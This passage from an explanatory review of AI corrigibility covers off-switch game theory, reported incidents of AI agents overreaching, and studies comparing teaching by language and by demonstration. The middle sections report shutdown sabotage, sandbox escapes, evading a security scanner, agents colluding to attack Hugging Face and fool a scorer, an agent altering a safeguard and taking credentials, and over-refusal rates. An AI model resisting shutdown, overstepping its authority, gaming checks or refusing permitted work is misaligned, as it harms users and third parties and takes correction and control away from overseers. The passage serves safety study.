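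Rohin Shah, reviewing *Human Compatible* in his Alignment Newsletter, takes a position closer to Russell's. He argues that a robot with accurate beliefs would know by the time it stopped learning that people don't like being killed. He also thinks it would hardly be a catastrophe if a robot disabled its switch, did nothing and watched until it understood the objection. He reports that the book's own answer is for the robot never to rule out any hypothesis completely. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more when those explain people's behaviour badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation.

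According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. A broad prior makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some of Ruth's preferences, such as her view on taking the neighbour's milk, may never affect anything the robot sees her do. Once the robot expects to learn nothing more, it will act on the average of its remaining beliefs. The robot can ask Ruth about the milk, but only if it has a reason to think the question is worth asking.

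### When the robot's reward function is wrong

A programming error can remove the robot's reason to defer even if it remains uncertain. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a single wrong sign. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for the assistance game.)

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is always worth 1. The machine isn't given θ but gets evidence about it from the person's orders. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

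The faulty machine therefore assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are higher than the 1 for the safe alternative and the 0 for shutting down, so no order she gives can change its decision, whatever the machine learns from the order about θ. In 5 per cent of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 she can gain at best.

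Carey then considers several repairs.

- **Hard-wired shutdown.** Designers can force the machine to obey a shutdown order. The person can then order the safe action and follow it with a shutdown order. Working machines earn 1, she stops the faulty ones, and the average result is 0.9. But if the machine can take a route that avoids the switch altogether, the faulty ones will take it.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty machines now shut down, but so do the working ones, and nobody gets anything done.
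- **Compensation.** Designers can pay the machine exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down, an idea called *utility indifference*. A tiny cost of avoiding the switch is then enough to keep the machine from doing so, but a tiny benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make it avoid the switch.

Carey also criticises Milli and colleagues' proposed check for missing features, in which the robot obeys for a while and compares the person's orders with its own predictions. Suppose the robot can't tell real coffee from decaf and always makes decaf. It will predict Ruth's orders for "coffee" perfectly, pass the check and go on making decaf. If it confused shutting down with some other action in the same way, it would pass the check and then ignore her orders to stop.

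Carey accepts that every safety measure depends on some part of the system working, and the disagreement is about how much. The off-switch theorem requires correct beliefs and a correct reward function, which are the parts most likely to be wrong when somebody tries to turn the machine off. Carey would rather rely on a small shutdown module whose code engineers could verify, in a machine that has no reason to remove it. The paper doesn't show how to ensure the machine has no such reason, though Carey thinks this is feasible within the assistance game.

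### How much the two sides can tell each other

With the off switch, Ruth can only tell the robot to stop or let it continue. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that this limit alone can make the robot disobey when it has more than one job to do. Suppose it proposes to buy the hotel coffee and Ruth tells it to shut down. It learns that she doesn't want hotel coffee, but she might still want the tea from next door. If it shuts down, it can never offer her the tea, so it stays on and proposes the tea next.

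Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third signal, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot down. If Ruth tells the robot to shut down when she could have said "wait", she must think that nothing else it might do would be worthwhile, so it has no reason to stay on.

Other changes to the game also cause problems. People find long plans hard to judge, and a robot that expects them to make mistakes has more reason to ignore a shutdown order. The robot could ask about one small step at a time instead, but a robot that needs approval before it picks up each mug is practically useless. And when questions have a cost, not asking is sometimes best, as with Ruth's 4-dollar coffee. Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that when their robots fail, they usually pause or seek more information, and seldom go ahead with the plan that the person has just rejected.

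The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the code it has written works only on 1.0 or only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running 1.0 code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly, with a payoff of −1, while running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5.

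If the assistant always asks, the user should agree only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, because the user can then infer from the question that the code is new. The assistant skips the question for old code even though it has the right objective and the user never makes a mistake.

Garber and colleagues prove that letting the assistant say a limited amount more about its code can make it ask less often. For example, suppose Ruth has sent the robot to buy something for tea. She knows whether her sister, her father or nobody is coming, and the robot knows what the shop has left. All nine combinations are equally likely, and each purchase is worth the following to her.

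| | Nobody is coming | Her sister is coming | Her father is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Walnut cake | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| Cheesecake | −3 | 4 | −2 |

If the robot can only ask "Shall I buy it?", its best policy is to ask every time. Ruth says yes if a guest is coming, and the average result is 0.89.

Now suppose it can send one of two messages with its question. Its best policy is to use one message for walnut cake and the other for cheesecake, so that Ruth can match the cake to the guest, and to buy biscuits without asking. This averages 1.22. If it also asked about biscuits, they would have to share a message with one of the cakes, and the average would be at most 1.11. With a third message, it can describe all three foods, and its best policy is again to ask every time, which averages 1.33.

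The last result reflects another of Garber and colleagues' theorems. If the machine can report everything it has observed, at least one optimal policy has it always defer to the person, but the machine never needs to defer if she can report all of her own observations. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can also make the machine defer less often.

In these examples the robot doesn't ask because not asking earns Ruth more, so they are less alarming than Carey's faulty machine. But the calculation includes only the payoffs in the table. If Ruth hates finding food in the house that she didn't approve, and the table leaves that out, the policy that is best according to the table is wrong for her. Garber and colleagues say it is an open question whether such situations are common in practice.

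### Limiting the request

The system's uncertainty about what Ruth wants is meant to make it consider concerns that her request leaves out. Ruth can also cover some of them by adding limits to the request. "Get me one coffee from a shop on this street, for up to 6 dollars, and give up at half past seven" takes a few more seconds to say than "Get me a coffee", and it rules out the expensive hotel.

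Each limit removes a different reason for excess. Asking for "one coffee" gives the robot no reason to stockpile, though it can still gain by raising its chance of success from 98 to 99 per cent. A rule that 95 per cent is good enough would also remove that incentive. With an expiry time, the robot loses nothing if Ruth switches it off at eight, when the task is over, but it still has a reason to avoid being switched off at seven. An expiry also weakens the incentive that Freedman and Gleave found, since a robot with no later tasks has no reason to stay on.

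Arbital makes a similar point about machines with "tasklike" preferences. If a machine has no use for resources beyond those its task needs, it may have no reason to conflict with people over the rest. This is a good reason to keep requests small. But Ruth can only write limits for problems she foresees. A robot that followed all her limits could still take the café's last coffee while an ambulance driver was waiting for it.

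A penalty for side effects covers things nobody has mentioned. Suppose coffee is worth 10 points, and the robot loses points for each unit of disturbance it causes. Grinding beans causes five units and a trip to the café causes one. At one point per unit, the café scores 9 and the grinder 5. At three points per unit, the café scores 7 and the grinder −5. At twelve points per unit, the robot does nothing, because even the café scores −2. Someone has to choose the penalty and define what counts as a disturbance. A simple count of changes also penalises those Ruth would welcome, such as a clean kitchen.

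Stated limits on an AI system's authority rule out some actions, however much they would help with a request. If touching the off switch instead carries a penalty of 100 points, the system will still touch it when doing so gains more than 100 points on an errand. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a more general result. In a broad class of environments where a machine can tamper with its own rewards or shut down, a machine that simply maximises a single reward function cannot meet all the usual conditions for accepting correction, whichever function it is given.

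Nayebi therefore uses five separate objectives in strict order of priority. The machine must defer to people, preserve their access to the switch, tell the truth, keep its impact low, and pursue a task reward that has an upper limit. No amount of success at the task can make up for failing a higher objective. The proofs cover tasks with several steps and incomplete information, but Carey's question still applies, because the machine needs correct versions of the higher objectives and has to recognise when they are at stake.

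*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies an existing goal so that the machine accepts an order to shut down and neither prevents nor causes that order. It relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to know when to give the order. A robot could therefore obey every request to stop and still do harm that Ruth never hears about.

Limits on authority must also specify whose requests to stop count, and when. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the fixed button with a requirement that a machine respect shutdown requests in specified circumstances. Those circumstances could exclude requests from Ruth's toddler nephew. But the machine would have to recognise which circumstances it was in, and a robot with the goal of fetching coffee would have an incentive to decide that Ruth's request to stop didn't qualify.

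## Do current AI agents pursue requests at the expense of everything else?

Current AI agents sometimes pursue requests at the expense of everything else, but on most tasks they don't. An *agent* here is a language model that can act as well as answer, for example by running programs, browsing the web or sending messages. In tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents tampered with chess games, sabotaged a shutdown and broke into another company's servers. They usually did this when they had no permitted way to finish the task, and some of the same models kept to permitted actions when given clearer instructions.

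### Winning at chess and allowing a shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win against a strong chess engine (Bondarenko et al., *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2025). Models that reason at length before they act, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, often tampered with the game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. A person who asks for a win at chess presumably wants one within the rules, or to be told that the opponent is too strong.

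In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade also tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. Palisade tried several wordings of an instruction to allow the shutdown, from a polite request to a command with priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the sabotage but didn't end it, even when the instruction left little doubt about what the user wanted.

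A larger version of the study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to complete the task, though rates varied widely between models. Developers put standing instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. The models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers generally expect the system prompt to take priority.

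*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is more sceptical, arguing that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist it when the result would be a catastrophe. Results from a maths quiz can support the first claim but are far from establishing the second.

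### What clearer instructions changed

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). The user had asked the model to answer all the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop it from submitting those answers. Perhaps the instructions didn't make clear which request took priority.

They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version. They counted an episode as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for another problem, which triggered the shutdown.

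| What the user told the model | When the shutdown came | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | Before it could submit its answers | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one is announced | Before it could submit its answers | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | Before it could submit its answers | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | Before it could submit its answers | 100% |
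| No order of precedence | After it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent in the first row makes the model look worse than it was, because without any instruction about shutdown it often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which many users would want. Failing to comply was harder to justify once the user had told it to allow the shutdown. In the 16 per cent of episodes where it then didn't comply at once, it sometimes only looked around the file system but sometimes tried to disable the shutdown. Whenever it failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least keeping its progress. In 89 per cent of these episodes, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

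The instruction that produced full compliance also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in about 500 episodes each. Palisade's clearest wording worked less well, both in Palisade's test and in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of it. One difference is that Rajamanoharan and Nanda's instruction told the model to keep asking for the next problem. They had noticed that the model sometimes did nothing because it took doing nothing to be the way to accept a shutdown. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and even 1,000 episodes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about three in 1,000.

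The post concludes that the test shows a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and gives little evidence of a drive to survive. Palisade's results don't require such a drive either, since the models resisted shutdown to finish a task. A reader objected that the clarified instruction might have outweighed the model's reason for avoiding shutdown without removing it. People can't write an instruction against every harmful action that would help with a task, and longer training on longer tasks may strengthen the reasoning behind such actions. A co-author replied that the model may have reasoned only about the quiz in front of it, with no general tendency to preserve itself. The reader answered that such reasoning was the worry because it applies to nearly every task.

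Ruth would find the robot equally hard to stop whatever its reason. But the reason matters to a designer, because one sentence can correct a robot that is only confused about her priorities.

### Incidents in 2026

Agents have since overreached in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI staff set it to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under the contest's rules, entrants post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the agent followed those rules instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then posted publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants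 had already seen the method and used it.

The word "only" had made clear what the user wanted. The contest rules conflicted with that, but they came from a document the agent read while working, and the sandbox was further evidence that nobody wanted the results outside it. Earlier models faced the same conflict, but they failed to get out of the sandbox and gave up on the public post. Persistence and skill therefore seem to explain the difference better than any change in how the models understood the request.

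In a second case from the same account, the agent tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the agent disguised what it was doing and said so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI suspended access to the model until it had added new tests, training and monitoring. OpenAI does not say how often such incidents happened.

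The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved far more agents. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular security flaw. To prove it succeeded, the agent retrieves a hidden code called a *flag*. The agents were supposed to work separately, and some received impossible tasks by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

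About 1,200 agents found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, and others on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce flags without solving their tasks. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. At least a fifth of the agents they studied showed interest in altering records of their own work. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not a person.

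OpenAI wanted to know which problems its models could solve, so the useful response to an impossible task was to report that it was impossible. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which an agent pursuing only its own request would have had no reason to do.

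The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not cover earlier incidents during training. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI published its own technical report, which the investigators did not see beforehand or check. According to a later OpenAI document, that report also found that difficult ExploitGym problems were central to the incident.

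Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents escaping their sandboxes in internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These are counts rather than rates, so they can't show which model is more prone to overreach.

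In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. The coverage gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

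### How often agents overreach

Developers publish some rates in *system cards*, documents that describe a model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or worked around an action that a safety reviewer had refused | 5% | 0% |
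| Attacked an off-limits system while stuck on a very hard or impossible task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Did something serious that the user would probably object to, in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first three tests put the model in situations chosen to provoke misconduct, without its usual safeguards. The last test is the closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents, had each model redo the final step in a simulation, and used a monitoring system to flag misconduct. Serious flags were for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Sol received 73 serious flags. Astra received 34, or about one in every 1,600 tasks. If that rate held outside OpenAI, someone who gave Astra twenty such tasks a day would see serious misconduct about once every 80 days.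 About 14 per cent of Astra's tasks and 19 per cent of Sol's received minor flags.

The card describes several serious cases involving Astra. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra took the service's secret credential and used it to read messages. In another, a user asked for an hourly helper to deal with failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement to approve each action. Both users probably wanted their problems fixed, but neither had agreed to the access that Astra took.

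In a third case, the user had asked for emergency changes to go live straight from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra altered the safeguard. The user may well have wanted that outcome, but whoever installed the safeguard presumably didn't, and the user might not have had the authority to override it. An agent that works only from one person's request can easily miss what other people want and the limits of that person's authority.

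The UK AI Security Institute got less reassuring results when it gave Astra simulated hard cybersecurity tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), Astra attacked outside software projects that had nothing to do with the task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do this, the reverse of their order in OpenAI's tests. An agent can therefore leave a forbidden system alone in one setting and attack an unrelated one in another. OpenAI warns that a score of zero on its test doesn't show that Astra would respect other limits.

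These were simulations, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the coding tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown it, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. In the institute's tests, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it may attack only when it correctly concludes that they are. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before they overreached.

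*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from flag rates on everyday tasks. The objection seems right for rare situations, where the stakes may be highest. The rates are more useful to someone like Ruth, who wants to know how often an agent on an ordinary errand will do something she wouldn't want.

### Agents that stop too soon

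An agent can also fail by giving up or by asking permission for everything. OpenAI calls the tendency to stop before a task is complete "model laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this but had become worse at staying within its scope. According to Digital Trends, Jain said that the right balance between the two is hard to find.

Developers have published less about this failure than about overreach, but OpenAI does report how often its models refuse harmless requests. Astra refuses fewer of them than Sol overall, but in a test of harmless biology questions it refused 2.2 per cent, against 1.1 per cent for Sol. Astra was also safer on dangerous biology questions, and that caution may explain some of the extra refusals. But refusal rates don't measure how often a model abandons a job halfway, and one could fall while the other rises.

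It is also hard to tell when an agent has stopped too soon. On the very hard cybersecurity tasks in OpenAI's test, Astra succeeded legitimately only 1.3 per cent of the time. In almost all the other cases, the right thing to do was to admit failure. A measure of laziness that counted every unfinished task would penalise the model for doing so, and training on it would encourage the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack.

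Asking has drawbacks too. If an agent had asked for approval before each of the 54,218 coding tasks, it could have prevented at most 34 serious actions, or one for about every 1,600 interruptions. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI made the first version of its new monitoring deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. Asking also doesn't help if nobody answers. In the UK institute's tests, Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even when its reasoning had identified them as automated.

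### Why agents overreach

An agent might overreach because it takes the request literally, because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, or because its instructions were unclear or conflicting. If it takes requests literally, it should be expected to do whatever the words allow and avoid whatever they forbid. If training is the cause, overreach should vary between models given the same instructions and be most evident on hard tasks. If unclear instructions are the cause, clearer ones should solve the problem.

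The idea that agents read requests literally fits the chess games, since a request to win doesn't mention the rules. It also fits part of OpenAI's diagnosis of its coding agents, which is that they are too eager to finish and assume an action is allowed unless someone has plainly forbidden it. But it doesn't fit the agent that posted publicly after being told to post only to Slack. It doesn't seem to fit the Hugging Face agents either, because they could already produce the flags they had been told to find and went on for days only because they expected the scorer to reject those flags.

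The evidence for unclear instructions as an explanation is stronger, because some researchers changed only the instructions. In the shutdown test, stating which request came first raised Gemini's compliance from 84 to 100 per cent. When the UK institute told Astra more explicitly that the internet was off limits, attacks on outside projects fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. OpenAI also tested *dots*, always-on agents that run on Astra, by changing their permissions partway through a task. The agents responded correctly in all 17 cases where the change was explicit, and all four flagged cases involved some ambiguity about what they were allowed to do.

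Even so, clearer instructions can't fully solve the problem. In a sample of the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra reasoned about the limits of its task every time but still often exceeded them. People can also forbid only what they foresee, as with the limits Ruth might add to her coffee request, and few would think to rule out an attack on an unrelated software project.

Unclear instructions cause more problems on long tasks. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6 per cent of runs included a moderate breach, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, compared with 19.7 per cent with ten. OpenAI had also found that its models were worse at recalling instructions on long runs, and that training them to recall instructions helped. Some overreach may therefore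 come from failing to recall a clear instruction.

One set of tests in the system card allows a rough comparison between the effects of giving clearer instructions and changing the model. The agents did office work in simulated email, sales and other applications, with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. OpenAI ran each model with and without a policy that told it when to ask for the user's approval. The figures show how often something went wrong.

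| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's rate, but Astra's rate was lower still, even without the policy. This suggests that how a model fills the gaps in its instructions matters at least as much as the gaps themselves. The models differ in many other ways, including general ability, so the table can't show that any particular change in training was responsible.

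Other evidence points to training. Models often learn by attempting tasks that an automated scorer grades, and the Hugging Face agents put most of their effort into satisfying a scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an off-limits system in more than half of the runs where its task was very hard or impossible, which is when a habit of finishing no matter what would show. In GPT-6.1 Astra, a drop in giving up came with a rise in overreaching, though that is only one model. The evidence so far best fits a learned habit of finishing tasks, which does the most damage where instructions leave room for it.

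To confirm this, researchers would need to change one part of the training at a time and repeat the tests, but outsiders rarely have the access to do so. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

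## When does telling work better than showing?

Telling generally works better when a rule is complicated and both sides have words for the things it depends on. Showing works better when they lack those words, or when the person knows what she wants but can't describe it. Much of the evidence comes from teaching games, in which researchers can have one group teach something through chat and another teach the same thing by demonstration.

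### When teacher and learner see different things

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) paired people online to play a game. One player knew what the objects were worth. The other, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot to one of four clusters of five objects and collect the valuable ones. Circles earned points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined how many points a circle earned or a square lost. For half the pairs, the best objects were pink circles, worth 8 to 10 points each.

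Learners saw each object's shape and colour but didn't know what they meant. Teachers saw how many points each object was worth, and some could also see the shapes and colours. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. The average scores of the 164 pairs were as follows.

| | Teacher saw shapes, colours and points | Teacher saw only points |
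|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chatting with a teacher who couldn't see the shapes and colours didn't help. People who could see the points for themselves averaged 168.

Chat teachers who saw what the learner saw wrote messages such as "pink is high positive", which the learner could use in every later round. The others could only refer to particular objects, for example by saying that the first one was worth −7, which was little help in the next round, when the objects were in different places. Most demonstrators played as well as they could, whether or not they saw the shapes. If the valuable objects are circles, the learner can see that the teacher is collecting circles, even if the teacher can't see the shapes.

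Suppose Ruth's kitchen robot can't see colour. If she asks it to use the coffee in the green tin, it can't tell which tin she means, but it can learn by watching her pick it up.

When both players saw the same features, chat and demonstration produced almost equal scores, but learners learned different things. The researchers inferred which features each learner valued from that person's last three rounds, much as inverse reinforcement learning would. Learners who had watched demonstrations placed more weight on circles in general. Only learners whose chat teachers saw the same features as they did gave enough weight to the best combination of shape and colour. Many chat teachers named the best objects immediately but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

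### Complicated rules

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) used a similar game to find out what happens when the rule becomes harder. There were eight kinds of object, each blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and each object was now worth either 1 or −1. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as colour. Intermediate rules combined two, so that solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes might be worth 1 and all the others −1. The hardest rules involved all three features.

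An intermediate rule in Ruth's kitchen might be that she takes milk in hot coffee and iced tea, but not in iced coffee or hot tea. Neither the drink nor the temperature alone is enough to predict whether she wants milk.

In the first experiment, 416 people played ten rounds in pairs, and the learners then said what they thought each of the eight kinds was worth. Learners taught through chat did better, and their lead grew with the difficulty of the rule. In the study's statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with chat as with demonstration for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest.

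Telling can work better than showing partly because there are many possible preferences. Eight kinds of object can be divided into good and bad in 2⁸, or 256, ways, and a teacher can specify any of them in one sentence. When the teacher instead demonstrates by taking or leaving an object, the learner finds out about at most one kind, and a cluster of five objects can't include all eight. The learner also can't be sure that the teacher left an object on purpose, because the time may have run out.

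The learner has to guess what a demonstration leaves out, and people seem to guess something simple. Someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is. In the experiment, learners who watched demonstrations tended to learn simpler rules than those taught through chat, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. Ruth's robot could make the same mistake. If she drinks hot coffee with milk most mornings, it may learn that she takes milk in all coffee and put some in her iced coffee.

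A second experiment, with 568 people, tested why language had done better. The researchers removed the shapes, colours and fills from some teachers' screens, as in the 2020 game, and used only the simple and intermediate rules. This barely affected demonstrators. Chat teachers who could no longer see the features wrote more but conveyed less, and their learners struggled with the intermediate rule. Even with the simple rule, these pairs scored fewer points over the ten rounds than pairs who used demonstrations. Chat teachers could still have listed the value of every object in every round, and one teacher did this.

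Language therefore depends on both sides having names for the features that matter. Those names must also mean the same thing to both, as with the joystick user and the robot arm in the introduction.

Most people in these experiments demonstrated in the simplest way. Three quarters of the demonstrations in the second experiment earned the highest possible score for the level, which suggests that the teachers were mainly playing well. In Ho and colleagues' experiments with coloured tiles, by contrast, people who were asked to show a partner something took detours to make it clearer. Language might have outperformed demonstration by less if the demonstrators had done more of this.

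### Unseen cases and inexperienced teachers

The people in these games already shared a language. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) ran a similar comparison with pairs of neural networks that started with no shared words, in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*.

In each game, every colour and shape had a value that only the teacher knew. The student had to choose the best of three objects, but the teacher didn't know which three they would be. A language teacher could send up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, and the pair had to learn what the symbols meant during training. A demonstration teacher could send two examples, each showing which of three objects it would choose. Each pair trained on 80 per cent of the possible ways of assigning the values and was tested on the rest.

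They made the task harder by adding colours and shapes, which multiplies the possibilities quickly.

| Colours and shapes | Ways to assign the values | Possible sets of three objects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 36 | 84 |
| 4 of each | 576 | 560 |
| 5 of each | 14,400 | 2,300 |
| 6 of each | 518,400 | 7,140 |

With three colours and three shapes, demonstration worked better in the test. The two methods had done about equally well in training, but the language pairs had only about 29 assignments to practise on, and their symbols didn't work as well for new ones. With more colours and shapes, language did better than demonstration. The language students did about as well with five of each as with four, and only slightly worse with six, while the demonstration students got steadily worse.

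Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful generalisations. "Red is good" applies to any three objects that include a red one, whereas a demonstration involves three particular objects. If the teacher chooses a red square over a blue circle and a green triangle, the student can't tell whether the colour or the shape mattered.

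Yu and colleagues also varied the teacher's competence by training it on between 70 and 5 per cent of the possible assignments. Demonstration became much less effective at around 20 per cent. At 5 per cent, students taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while those taught through language still did well above chance. In one run, the language teacher had only two messages, which can convey at most one bit. The student therefore learned very little about each game, but it could apply what it learned to objects the teacher had never shown it.

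This is weaker evidence about competence than it looks, because the teacher and student trained together. The student had presumably seen fewer assignments too, and its inexperience may account for some of the difference. A person can also be competent in some ways and not others. If Ruth knows how she likes her milk frothed but can't froth it herself, she can ask for it, whereas a demonstration would show the robot how to make flat milk. If she can't say what makes a cappuccino good but recognises a good one when she tastes it, she may do better to pick out examples.

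The networks did better with demonstrations in the easiest games, and Yu and colleagues predict that people might too. The 2023 experiment doesn't support this prediction for people who already share a language, since chat did at least as well as demonstration even for the simplest rules. The prediction seems more likely to hold for a person and a machine that haven't yet agreed on what their signals mean.

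### Examples and instructions for language models

A person can give a language model either demonstrations or a request by typing. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of naming capital cities. A prompt can list Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago, and France and Paris, and end with Egypt. Or it can tell the model to give each country's capital. Given Egypt, the model should answer "Cairo" either way.

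Davidson and colleagues wanted to know whether the two prompts have the same effect inside the model. For each kind of prompt, they looked at the model's *attention heads*, components that pass information from one part of a text to another.

1. They found the 20 heads that did most to produce correct answers across about 50 tasks.
2. For each task, they averaged what those heads produced and added the averages together. The result is a *function vector*, a list of numbers that stands for the task.
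3. They added the function vector to the model's internal activity while it read a prompt that didn't explain the task, to see whether it would perform the task anyway.

Function vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. But they relied on mostly different attention heads from the function vectors from demonstrations. Of the 20 heads used for each type, seven were shared in the smaller of the two main model sizes and four in the larger. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which might explain why prompts that combine instructions with examples often do well. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes worked just as well, so part of the gain may come from a stronger push in the same direction. These were small open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

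Other studies have measured what examples add to a request. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) gave AI agents 43 tasks described in ordinary language and counted a task as passed if the agent succeeded in at least two of three attempts.

| What the agent received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 33 (76.7%) |
| The request and a plain log of someone's actions | 37 (86.0%) |
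| The request and a demonstration organised into a hierarchy | 39 (90.7%) |

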